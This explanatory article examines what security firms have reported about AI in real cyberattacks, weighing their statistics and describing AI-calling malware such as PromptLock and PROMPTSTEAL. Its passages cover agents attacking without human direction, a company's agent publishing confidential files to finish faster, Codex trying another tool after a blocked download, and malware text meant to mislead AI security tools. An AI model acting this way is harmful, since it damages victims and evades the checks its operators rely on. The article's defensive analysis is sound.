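# What commercial threat intelligence firms have observed of AI agents in real attacks

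## How can a security firm tell that an attacker used AI?

Threat intelligence firms track the people who break into computer networks, and the firms sell what they learn. Businesses and governments pay them for subscriptions to reports, security software, or help after a break-in. In recent years the firms have also reported on attackers' use of artificial intelligence, and most of what the public knows about the subject comes from them or from the companies that make the AI models.

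Five names come up repeatedly. CrowdStrike, an American company, makes the Falcon security software and employs analysts who look for intruders on its customers' machines. Mandiant, which Google bought in 2022, specialises in incident response, which means investigating and cleaning up a break-in for the victim. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) publishes Google's research on attackers and draws on Mandiant's cases. Unit 42 is the research and incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and other security products. ESET is a Slovak maker of antivirus software.

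Security firms' reports are evidence, since few other people get to examine a fresh break-in, but they are also advertising. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which presented GTIG's quarterly findings on 16 November 2026, appeared under a link for booking a product demonstration. A companion post from the same day, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promoted Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Google's language model, Gemini. The web page for CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) mixes its statistics with criticism of rivals who "retrofit AI features onto legacy architectures".

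The firms' commercial bias does not make their findings false. It mainly affects which attacks get publicity, because a new kind of attack makes headlines more easily than the many ordinary ones that use stolen passwords. Statements that go against a firm's commercial interest therefore deserve extra weight. For example, Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report, that the firm does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

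### Three degrees of AI involvement

"The attacker used AI" can mean that a chatbot corrected the spelling in an email, or that an AI system stole from a company by itself. A simple example of an intrusion helps to separate these cases. A thief gets into a company's web server through an unpatched flaw, finds a stored password there, uses it to open the customer database, and copies the records.

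In an AI-assisted attack, a person does all of this with help from a language model, which might explain the flaw or fix a script that keeps crashing.

A semi-autonomous attack needs an AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools and chooses each action based on the result of the last one. For example, a thief might break into a server and have the agent search it for a password. The agent runs a command, reads the output and picks another command until it finds the password. The thief then decides whether to go on to the database. This attack is semi-autonomous because the agent carried out a whole stage, while a person directed or approved others.

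In an autonomous attack, the attacker gives an AI agent a goal or a list of addresses and starts it. No person directs or approves the steps after that, though a person still chose the goal and usually set up the tools. Computer worms have spread unattended since the 1980s by repeating fixed instructions, but an agent can try something its operator never wrote down if its first attempt fails.

The company's own logs could look much the same in all three versions, with an odd request to the web server, a search through files, a login, and a large transfer of data. An investigator generally needs evidence from the attacker's side to tell the versions apart.

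### Where the evidence comes from

Incident response gives the most reliable evidence of what happened to a real victim. Investigators copy disks, collect logs and recover the programs that the intruder left behind. Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025. But the evidence still has large gaps. Kutscher notes that companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, while intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days, so the logs showing how they got in were gone before anyone looked. Routers and similar devices often have no monitoring software.

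Commands issued faster than a person can type may be a sign of AI in a victim's logs, but an ordinary script can issue them that fast too. Mandiant found that the median time between one gang's break-in and its hand-over to a second gang fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It attributes the drop to the first gang now installing the second gang's malware in advance.

Telemetry, the activity records that a security product or online service sends back to its maker, covers far more machines than investigators could visit. It also includes failed attacks, which makes it good for counting, but it can be hard to tell what the counts measure. CrowdStrike, using intelligence gathered from July 2025 to June 2026, advertises that AI agents triggered "detection leads", signs of trouble for an analyst to follow up, at 2.5 times the rate of humans. Its summary doesn't separate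 agents that intruders ran from agents that customers' own staff had installed. Legitimate coding assistants also run commands and open files quickly, so they may account for some of the leads.

Security firms get some of their malware samples from VirusTotal, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a suspicious file for dozens of antivirus programs to check. If a sample contains instructions for a language model and code that sends them to one, somebody almost certainly built it to consult a model while it runs. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware that changes its behaviour during an attack by consulting a model. But an upload doesn't show that the file was used in an attack, because criminals upload files to see whether antivirus programs catch them, and researchers upload experiments. ESET, for example, found PromptLock, ransomware that calls a model, on VirusTotal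 and not in anybody's network.

Attackers also leave their own servers open to the internet by mistake, and whoever finds one can read the tools, settings and target lists on it. Unit 42 saw the contents of one such server in July 2026, after an attacker's agent started a file server in its own home directory. "We could see them testing and trying various attacks," Unit 42's Andy Piazza told IT Brew. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that GTIG likewise used victim data on a staging server to work out that a system called exploit_agent had targeted French websites. GTIG says the system attacked without a human in the loop.

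Such servers show what an attacker had, which may be more than the attacker used. The security company Hunt.io recovered parts of a remote-control tool, VShell, from a server that also held material on Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Its analysts wrote in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* that the files did not show whether the attacker had used VShell against the ministry. The method also depends on luck and catches careless attackers more often than careful ones.

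Prompt logs come closest to direct observation of the attacker. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex keep a record of the user's requests on the computer where they run. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that Cisco Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, studied a large collection of these logs in August 2026 after hackers exposed them online by accident. A good log shows which decisions the person made and which the model made, so it is direct evidence of how much the AI was involved.

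AI session logs provide much less evidence about events outside the conversation than about the conversation itself. Talos could confirm that a model had written a set of campaign emails, but not that anyone had sent them. On another operator's server, it found AI sessions everywhere, but none that connected the AI to the cryptocurrency-mining tools stored there. Some users told the model that they were authorised testers, and Talos often could not determine whether that was true.

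The companies that host the models have the fullest record, because they can see an account's requests and the replies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, could therefore describe how attackers had used an agent to orchestrate an espionage campaign, which the company made public in November 2025. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes the gaps in this record. Providers see nothing of an attacker who downloads an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can copy, and runs it privately. An attacker can also divide the work among several providers so that each sees only part of it. Providers also decide whether to publish based on their own interests.

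### Why the victim rarely sees the model

When an attacker uses a hosted model, the model runs in its provider's data centre and the program that steers it runs on a machine the attacker controls. Only the resulting requests and commands reach the victim. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how this splits the evidence between the victim and the provider. The victim can see the harmful actions and the addresses they came from, but not the model or the account behind it. The provider has the account and the conversation but cannot observe what the agent did elsewhere. If a victim complains, the provider has no efficient way to find the right session among a great many.

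Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, faced this problem in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company could not at first say which model had powered the agent, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. OpenAI had separately noticed anomalies in an evaluation of its own models, and attribution followed only when the two investigations were connected. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions from the agent's own logs, which it recovered from an online sandbox for running code.

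Attackers sometimes install AI agents on a machine they have hijacked. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes one such machine, which had full installations of both tools. Investigators from the firm OpenAnalysis obtained the prompts and session logs along with the machine.

Researchers are also trying to identify the model from its behaviour alone. For *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that required an attacking agent to supply some text, such as a written record of the change it wanted to make, before it could steal anything. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include, so the researchers compared each text with samples from known models. They also used some decoys to ask the agent for its model's name. Using both kinds of clue, they identified the right model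 out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the writing still helped to identify them. However, these were test attacks with a known list of candidates, and a company must have the decoys in place before the intruder arrives.

Google sees more than most security firms because Mandiant, which it owns, investigates attacks at the victims, and Gemini's records show what some attackers asked for. GTIG's report for the third quarter of 2026 combined Mandiant's cases with its own tracking of attackers and detections from Google's platforms, according to CyberInsider. If an attacker uses Gemini against a company that then calls in Mandiant, GTIG can compare the prompts with the damage. Google loses much of this advantage when the attacker uses another company's model.

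### The zero-day of May 2026

GTIG was in that weaker position with its best-known finding of the spring. The 11 May issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports the first zero-day exploit that the group believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day is a software flaw that somebody exploits before the software's maker knows of it or has fixed it. Prominent criminal groups were working together and planned to use the exploit on many targets. GTIG alerted the software's maker and thinks that it may have prevented the attack.

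The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. A short Python program exploited the flaw to let its user skip two-factor authentication, the second check that follows a password. The user still needed valid login details.

GTIG does not believe that the criminals used Gemini, but it concluded from the code that they had used AI. The script had detailed help menus, the neat layout of a textbook example, and many tutorial-style comments, which a criminal has little reason to write. It also included a score for the flaw on CVSS, the industry's standard severity scale. GTIG calls that score hallucinated, meaning that a model made it up. The software's maker did not yet know about the flaw, so there should have been no published score to copy.

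The type of flaw also suggested to GTIG that the attacker had used AI. A developer had written an exception into the login rules based on a mistaken assumption about what could be trusted. Conventional testing tools look for crashes and badly handled input, and this kind of flaw involves neither. GTIG argues that language models are increasingly able to infer what a developer intended and notice where the code contradicts it. GTIG concluded with "high confidence" that the attacker had used a model to "support the discovery and weaponization" of the flaw.

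That conclusion is better supported for weaponization than for discovery. The comments and the invented score are good evidence that a model wrote much of the script, but weak evidence that AI found the flaw. A person could have found it by reading the code, as people have long found such errors, and then asked a model to write the exploit, and the script would look the same. The type of flaw makes discovery by AI only plausible. Individual stylistic clues can also be weak evidence. ReliaQuest, a security firm that catalogues "AI tells" in attackers' code, concedes that generic variable names alone do not prove AI use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more broadly that incident reports and threat intelligence "rarely allow for confident attribution" of a trend to AI.

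The script provides even less evidence of who directed the work. A criminal might have questioned a chatbot for weeks, or pointed an agent at the tool's source code and returned to a finished exploit. GTIG's word "support" fits either case, and without prompts or session logs, the evidence establishes at most that an AI-assisted attack was in preparation. Unlocked's *Google Caught the First AI-Generated Zero-Day. Now What?*, a newsletter article from the login-security company Everykey, reports GTIG's belief as a confirmation and describes the exploit as "engineered autonomously for mass exploitation".

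## What do the headline figures for 2024 and 2025 measure?

Most of the headline figures for 2024 and 2025 measure things such as the number of phone scams or the total output of certain gangs. Security firms summarize thousands of attacks each year in a few percentages. News stories repeat these as measurements of how much attackers use AI, but the link to AI often comes from the press release rather than the data.

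### Voice phishing

In voice phishing, a criminal phones an employee, often posing as the company's IT support, and talks the employee into revealing a password or handing over control of a computer. According to CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025), which covers 2024, such attacks rose by 442 per cent between the first and second halves of the year. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting team, OverWatch, detected 49 intrusions from January to June and 266 from July to December. Because the increase starts from about eight cases a month, a few busy gangs could have produced it.

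In its press release for the report, CrowdStrike (2025) wrote that "AI-driven phishing and impersonation tactics fueled" the 442 per cent rise in voice phishing. The report's section on voice phishing instead attributes the rise to security software, which had become better at catching intruders on computers, so criminals turned to deceiving people. Some gangs filled an employee's inbox with spam and then phoned offering to fix it. Criminals also advertised on forums for English speakers to make the calls, so they evidently still wanted human callers. The press release names three gangs, which CrowdStrike calls Curly Spider, Chatty Spider and Plump Spider, but none of the steps the report describes in their attacks involves AI. On its blog the same day, CrowdStrike (2025) gave the 442 per cent figure without crediting AI for the rise.

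Voice phishing grew by another 134 per cent from 2024 to 2025. In August 2026, CrowdStrike said criminals favour it because "human-to-human interaction" is persuasive and phone calls leave little evidence.

The report covers AI in 2024 in a separate chapter, where the strongest evidence concerns fraud. In February 2024, fraudsters used deepfake video of a company's finance chief and other staff to trick the victim into transferring 25.6 million dollars. North Korean operatives, whom CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima, sometimes used AI-written profiles and AI-generated photographs to apply for software jobs under false names. OverWatch responded to 304 incidents involving this group, but CrowdStrike does not say how many involved AI.

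The evidence of AI use in hacking itself was much thinner. In March 2024, CrowdStrike recorded its first confirmed case of criminals sending spam with content probably written by AI. An exploit probably written with AI the following month did not work. In the report's foreword, the company's chief executive called malicious use of AI "largely iterative and evolutionary". The report therefore supports the claim that AI helped some fraudsters in 2024, but not that it caused the boom in phone scams.

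### Attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries"

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gave the headline figure for 2025, reporting that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89 per cent from 2024. CrowdStrike uses the label for groups of attackers that have adopted AI, whether to translate a fake web page or to write malware. The figure appears to include all of a group's attacks, regardless of how much each one relied on AI.

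Punk Spider, a ransomware gang, is the clearest example. A chart in the AI chapter of CrowdStrike's report appears to show the gang's incidents rising by 134 per cent. The ransomware chapter gives the same figure for the growth in all the Punk Spider intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, which reached 198 in 2025. The gang ran scripts written by Gemini to extract passwords from backup software, and probably used others written by the Chinese model DeepSeek to destroy evidence. But CrowdStrike does not say how many of the intrusions involved such scripts, and the matching percentages suggest that the chart includes all 198.

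CrowdStrike also does not state whether it compared the same groups in both years, which matters a great deal. Suppose there are only two gangs in the world, people carry out all of their attacks, and neither gang changes how often it attacks. Gang A has used a chatbot to polish its ransom notes since 2024, and Gang B starts doing so in 2025.

| Invented figures | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by Gang A | 100 | 100 |
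| Attacks by Gang B | 89 | 89 |
| All attacks | 189 | 189 |
| Attacks by gangs using AI that year | 100 | 189 |

The figure in the last row rises by 89 per cent, although the number of attacks has not changed and AI ran none of them. If the analyst had instead counted the attacks in both years by the two gangs that used AI in 2025, the rise would have been zero.

CrowdStrike adds that most of the groups that took up AI attacked more often in 2025 than in 2024, so groups newly counted as AI users are unlikely to explain the whole increase. But a group may attack more for other reasons, such as recruiting more people or finding an easier way in. Frequent attacks also give CrowdStrike more chances to catch a group using AI, so busy groups are more likely to be counted as AI users. Comparing them with similar groups that did not use AI would be a useful test, but CrowdStrike published no such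 comparison.

Despite the headline, CrowdStrike's analysts judged in the same report that AI mostly improved established techniques and that attackers had not adopted AI agents at scale.

Later descriptions presented this statistic about groups that use AI as one about attacks that use AI. By August, CrowdStrike was writing that "AI-enabled adversary activity" had surged by 89 per cent. CyberScoop's news article *CrowdStrike* described this as a surge in "AI-enabled malicious activity".

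CrowdStrike looked at attacks on software flaws for which somebody had published a proof of concept, a working demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. In the first half of 2026, 88 per cent of the attacks it observed came within 48 hours of publication. CyberScoop reported that attackers had weaponised 88 per cent of vulnerabilities "through AI" within 48 hours, but CrowdStrike had written that the pattern of rapid exploitation predates the widespread use of advanced AI in vulnerability research.

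### Whose agents set off the alarms?

The best-known AI figure in CrowdStrike's August 2026 Threat Hunting Report is the 2.5-to-1 ratio of detection leads triggered by agents to those triggered by humans. CrowdStrike (2026) listed the ratio in its press release under a heading that called AI a "force multiplier for adversaries", so readers could easily mistake it for the ratio of attackers' agents to human attackers.

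CrowdStrike's other publications point to the customers' own agents. *AIDR*, its white paper for a product that monitors companies' AI systems, illustrates the ratio with what it calls a representative incident. A company's agent, assigned to share project files with colleagues, put them on a public file-sharing service because that was the quickest way to finish. Nobody had hijacked the agent. CrowdStrike's blog (2026) connected the ratio to "widespread AI adoption" among customers, which makes malicious activity harder to distinguish from expected behaviour. Adam Meyers, who leads the company's work on attackers, told CyberScoop that the number gives a sense of how often people are using AI.

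Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) shows how innocent agents set off such alarms. The British security company examined a week of alerts from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Coding agents had repeatedly triggered rules Sophos wrote to catch intruders, most often rules against stealing passwords. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python programming language from its official website, using a Windows tool that attackers often abuse. When the security software blocked the attempt, Codex tried a different tool, much as a human intruder would. Sophos described the overall shift as "not large yet", so its data explain how a ratio like CrowdStrike's could arise but do not confirm its size.

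A lead is also far from being a confirmed attack. OverWatch handles about 14 million leads a day, or roughly five billion a year. It sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or one for about every 140,000 leads. A ratio for the notifications would be far more informative about intruders, but CrowdStrike has not published one.

CrowdStrike gives no split, but the available evidence suggests that customers' own agents account for most of the leads. An agent that puts confidential files on a public website is a security problem, but one that the company creates for itself. CrowdStrike uses the ratio to sell two kinds of product. In the white paper, it uses the ratio to sell protection against a company's own agents. On a sales page for its AI assistant for security analysts, it puts the ratio under a heading about "AI-accelerated adversaries".

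### The new count of automated attacks

The 2026 edition of CrowdStrike's Threat Hunting Report also widened its definition of an intrusion to include automated attacks. Earlier editions covered only interactive intrusions, in which a person works inside the victim's network by hand. Under the wider definition, CrowdStrike found about 4 per cent more intrusions than the year before. The previous edition reported growth of 27 per cent.

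CrowdStrike attributes the slowdown to attackers shifting effort from crude, high-volume campaigns to complex ones. The company does not say whether it revised the earlier year's total to include automated attacks. If it did not, part of the 4 per cent growth comes from the new definition, and hand-operated intrusions may have fallen. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) rightly warns against putting the old and new growth rates on one chart.

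An attack can count as "automated" here without an AI agent running it. One of the report's main examples is malware from a criminal group that CrowdStrike calls Altered Spider. The malware steals the passwords of people who maintain popular software packages, then uses them to publish infected versions of more packages. This way, the group compromised more than 300 packages in a single day. A fixed program can do that without using a language model, as computer worms have long shown. The new total therefore doesn't measure how much of the automation involved AI, and CrowdStrike gives no separate number for attacks run by agents.

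### Attacks "four times faster"

Unit 42's annual report uses a different kind of evidence, the break-ins its investigators handled for clients. Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, drew on more than 750 incidents to announce in a press release, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), that attackers were using AI at every stage and had become four times faster in a year.

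The speed figure covers only the fastest quarter of intrusions. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), a reprint of a company announcement, reports that these intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier, a factor of four. The figure does not measure the speed of a typical attack or compare attacks that used AI with those that did not.

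Attackers can be very fast without AI. In 2025 the gang Chatty Spider phoned an employee of an American law firm, persuaded them to allow remote access to a workstation, and began trying to copy files out within four minutes. In one 2026 case, Snarky Spider, another gang that got in by phone, went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. CrowdStrike notes that Snarky Spider downloads files manually. If more of Unit 42's cases in the second year were quick thefts like these, the 72-minute figure could reflect a change in the kind of crime as much as a change in tools.

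Attacks also began speeding up too early for AI to be the whole explanation. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the average time criminals take to move from the first computer they enter to another. It fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, before most criminals could have made much use of chatbots, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. Breakout time was down to 29 minutes by 2025. AI may have contributed to the later falls, but nobody has separated its effect from those of stolen passwords, better scripts and closer cooperation between gangs.

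Some months later, Unit 42 described the attacks in much calmer terms. *AI, Automation and Attacks*, its commentary on the report, found that they were "largely consistent with historical patterns" and still relied on stolen passwords, phishing, known software flaws and ransomware. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, said that the team had not seen a meaningful shift in capabilities, and that market demand for "AI impact" was driving a hype cycle that made AI-enabled campaigns look more common than they were. His colleague Richard Emerson put more weight on attackers' growing sophistication but agreed that AI had not introduced fundamentally different ways of attacking.

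Piazza's remark about the market also applies to his own employer. Palo Alto Networks (2026) launched a new version of its managed monitoring service on the day the 750-incident report came out. The announcement opened with a warning that attackers had compressed weeks into minutes as AI sped up business. Customers who believe that AI has made attackers four times faster have a good reason to buy round-the-clock monitoring.

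Mandiant reached a similar view to Piazza's from its own investigations. It judged that 2025 was not the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. That is consistent with AI-assisted attacks, but not with the idea that AI was behind most of the year's break-ins. The agent attacks that Google and Unit 42 reported in November 2026 came later, so they do not affect this judgement about 2025.

### Could the firms be undercounting AI?

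The firms can fairly reply that victims' logs rarely show whether an attacker used AI to choose targets, translate a phone script or debug malware. CrowdStrike acknowledged in its report on 2024 that "limited direct visibility" often hampers its analysis. There were therefore almost certainly more AI-assisted attacks in 2024 and 2025 than anyone could prove. The same limitation weakens the reassuring statements from Mandiant and Unit 42, whose investigators also work mainly from what attackers leave behind.

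The possibility that some attackers used AI undetected does not show that AI caused the 442 per cent rise in voice phishing, or that every Punk Spider intrusion was an AI attack. Undetected use also makes trends harder to read, because analysts are learning to recognise AI-written code. If they spot a larger share of it each year, recorded AI use will rise even when actual use stays the same.

The argument that AI use is undercounted is also stronger for attackers' preparation than for the results of their attacks. Investigators may not see the model, but they do see how the intruder got in, what the intruder did next and how long it took. If AI had given attackers new ways of breaking in during 2025, some should have appeared in the hundreds of cases Unit 42 examined, even if nobody could identify the model involved. Unit 42 mostly found attackers using familiar methods faster. That finding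 is compatible with a lot of hidden AI assistance, but it is weak evidence that AI had transformed the attacks themselves.

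## What was PromptLock, and has malware of its kind been used in attacks?

PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University (NYU), and there is no sign that anyone attacked a victim with it. It became famous because ESET found it, before NYU had announced it, and presented it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks a victim's files, and often copies them too, so that criminals can demand payment. Other malware that queries a language model while it runs has reached real targets. The clearest case is a Russian espionage tool that left very little for the model to decide.

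### From upload to correction

ESET found the PromptLock samples on VirusTotal on 25 August 2025. It knew only that someone had uploaded them from the United States that day, according to The Hacker News (2025). In a blog post the next day, ESET (2025) announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware". ESET said there that it had not seen PromptLock in attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. The function for destroying files seemed incomplete. The ransom instructions gave a Bitcoin address that apparently belongs to the currency's anonymous creator, so a victim's payment would not have reached the attacker.

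ESET's press release of 27 August was more dramatic (ESET, 2025). It dropped "known" from the headline and described a "potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate", but still called PromptLock a proof of concept. CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks* opened with ESET's claim to have found the first such ransomware "in the wild", a phrase that usually means in use against real targets. The article later reported that ESET's telemetry contained no evidence of use.

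The NYU researchers then contacted ESET. Md Raz, a doctoral student and their paper's lead author, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal during final testing. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned of the malware's origin two days after announcing its discovery. In a public update dated 3 September, ESET said the news supported its view that PromptLock was a proof of concept, but it maintained that PromptLock was the first known AI-powered ransomware.

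ESET's publications contradict some reports of what the company had believed about PromptLock. Its press release called the program a proof of concept a week before the update, so ESET did not add that caveat afterwards. The company did not know who had written the program, and its phrase "work in progress" allowed for a criminal author, but it never claimed to have found a working criminal tool. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* nevertheless states that ESET took the files for functional ransomware by malicious actors. On 5 September, Infosecurity Magazine added a note about an "initial belief it was criminal malware" below its own earlier report of ESET's caveat. ESET's experts had judged the samples correctly, although Raz told iTnews that the alarm showed such systems could "deceive security experts".

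### How PromptLock worked

Ordinary ransomware contains the code that finds and locks files. PromptLock instead contained fixed instructions in English, which it sent to a language model that wrote the code. ESET's samples used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The program could reach the model on a server elsewhere, so an attacker would not need to install the model on the victim's computer.

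The program first had the model write a small script to describe the machine and list the user's files. It ran the script and returned the output to the model, which checked whether the script had worked and suggested corrections if it had not. The model then picked out files that looked sensitive and tried to read them. Based on what it found, it chose to copy the files to the attacker, encrypt them or destroy them, and wrote a script to do so. Finally, it wrote a ransom note that mentioned the victim's files. The programmers had fixed the order of these stages and the three possible attacks, so the model had much less freedom than an agent that plans its own way through a network.

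The scripts differed on every run because a language model rarely writes the same program twice. This makes them harder to detect for antivirus software that compares files with known malware. But the program that requests the scripts stays the same from victim to victim, so ESET could publish digital fingerprints for seven samples of it.

PromptLock also depends on its connection to the model. If a company blocks that connection, the program has instructions but almost no code to carry them out. If malware relies on a commercial model, the provider can also close the account. Some developers have tried to get around this. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries four models from different companies and can continue if it loses one.

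### What the NYU team tested

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) tested the prototype on a Windows PC, a Linux company server and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that stood in for an industrial controller. Each machine held a few hundred files, including ten sensitive ones such as tax returns, staff records or safety settings. The researchers ran ten trials per machine and compared gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b.

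| Average result | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Files on the machine that the program listed | 98% | 98% |
| Sensitive files identified on the personal computer | 78% | 83% |
| Sensitive files identified on the company server | 72% | 78% |
| Sensitive files identified on the controller | 38% | 48% |
| Chosen files successfully copied, encrypted or destroyed | 90% | 96% |

The models did worst on the controller, where a file can be vital to the machinery without looking private. They almost always chose the attack that the researchers considered right for each machine: copying on the personal computer, encryption on the server and destruction on the controller. They also wrote a usable ransom note every time.

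The paper's success rates for whole stages look better than the figures in its table. It gives the larger model a success rate of 90 to 100 per cent for identifying sensitive files and defines success as finding all ten. But the model found only 69 per cent of them on average, so the stage rates must rest on a looser test. iTnews added to the confusion by reporting that the models flagged 63 to 96 per cent of the sensitive files. The 96 per cent figure is the share of already chosen files on which the attack worked.

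The larger model often refused to write code that would open the sensitive files, and this step succeeded in only 10 to 40 per cent of its runs, compared with 90 to 100 per cent for the smaller model. But a refusal did not stop the attack. In one run the researchers examined closely, the larger model refused to read the files but then wrote code that encrypted nine of the ten, so the refusal only made the ransom note less personal.

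The smaller model, the one used in ESET's samples, was poor at writing encryption code. Its code ran in eight trials but followed the intended method correctly in only one. An attacker could adapt the unlocking tool to handle most of the errors, but some might make the files unrecoverable even for the attacker, who would then struggle to get paid.

The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about 70 cents, based on 23,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) at the price of OpenAI's GPT-5. They did not test GPT-5, and they avoided commercial services partly because providers block such requests and suspend accounts. Open-weight models have no fee per request but need hardware, and NYU's server had two powerful graphics cards.

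The estimate also leaves out most of what a ransomware gang does. The experiments began with the program already running on the victim's machine. The team did not test how an attacker would get in, gain administrator rights, spread to other computers, evade security software or negotiate a ransom. It found that the prototype caused little of the disk activity that often reveals ransomware, but the run it monitored encrypted nine files, far fewer than a gang would lock to bring a company to a halt.

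### Malware linked to real attackers

By the time ESET announced PromptLock, attackers had already used malware that calls an AI model. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. The senders used hijacked accounts and posed as ministry officials (The Hacker News, 2025). The attachment contained malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG and GTIG calls PROMPTSTEAL. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state-controlled hacking group, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*.

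PROMPTSTEAL was malware disguised as an image generator. In the background, it queried Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder model for commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents, ran whatever commands it returned, and sent the results to the attackers. In November 2025, Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations. The prompt already specified what to collect, where to look and where to put the copies, so the model only had to write the commands. A programmer could have written them once and included them in the malware. Google did not report how many computers PROMPTSTEAL infected or what it stole.

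The same Google report opened with the claim that adversaries were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". It listed five examples and marked three as observed in operations. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, carries text meant to mislead AI security tools but does not use a model itself. The other two, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, do. QUIETVAULT steals developers' login tokens, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for other secrets. It relies more on the model's judgment than PROMPTSTEAL does, because a password can be hidden in almost any file. Google marked the remaining two examples as experimental. One was PromptLock, and its entry did not mention NYU, although the university's authorship had been public for two months.

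The other experimental example was PROMPTFLUX, which GTIG identified in June 2025. It is a dropper, a program that installs other software, and its developer wanted Gemini to keep rewriting the code so that antivirus programs would not recognise it. Gemini would have decided how to disguise the program, but not whom to attack or what to take. In some samples, the developer had switched off the self-rewriting function. GTIG concluded that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's device, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

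HONESTCUE, which GTIG found in September 2025, prompts Gemini to write the code that downloads and starts a second piece of malware. Here too, the developer had fixed the task, and the model supplied only the code. A single user had uploaded many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, perhaps to see whether antivirus programs would catch them. In February 2026, Google judged that the developer was probably one person or a small group still at the proof-of-concept stage. It did not link HONESTCUE to any known group and reported no victims.

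PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, comes closest to containing an AI agent. It sends Gemini a description of the screen, makes the tap or swipe that Gemini returns, and repeats this with the new screen until the task is done. When ESET revealed PROMPTSPY in February 2026, the malware used Gemini only to keep itself pinned in the phone's list of recent apps, so that the owner could not easily close it. The spying relied on a human operator, who could watch the screen and control the phone remotely.

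ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY in its telemetry and thought it might be a proof of concept. But somebody had uploaded the samples from Argentina, and ESET found traces of a website that had distributed them, along with a fake bank page apparently aimed at Argentinians. This is stronger evidence of criminal intent than there is for PROMPTFLUX or HONESTCUE, though it does not show that anyone fell victim.

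In May 2026, Google described a larger role for the AI in PROMPTSPY. GTIG had noticed that the program supplies Gemini's goal separately from the general instructions, and reasonably inferred that the developers meant to give Gemini other tasks. Google went further and presented PROMPTSPY as a sign of a shift toward "autonomous attack orchestration", but the only goal that either company described in detail was pinning the app.

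### What makes a sample the "first"?

In September 2025, researchers from the American security company SentinelOne presented MalTerminal, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a program for controlling a computer remotely. TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* explains that MalTerminal relied on an OpenAI service that closed in late 2023. It must therefore be well over a year older than PromptLock, which ESET had called the first of its kind. The Hacker News (2025) notes that there is no evidence that attackers have used MalTerminal either.

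SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes how researchers found MalTerminal by searching a year of VirusTotal uploads for written instructions to a model and for the access keys that commercial AI services require. Malware that uses a model cannot easily work without these. More than 7,000 files contained keys, and the researchers then had to work out which were malicious. A claim that a sample is the "first" of its kind therefore depends on who has searched, and how, as well as on what attackers have built.

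Whether PromptLock was first also depends on which malware counts. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, calls LAMEHUG the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack workflow. This makes sense if only malware used in attacks counts, but then PromptLock would not be a first of any kind. If unused samples count, MalTerminal is older. ESET could argue that MalTerminal is not itself ransomware, since ransomware is only one of its two options, but in February 2026 it simply repeated that PromptLock was the first known case.

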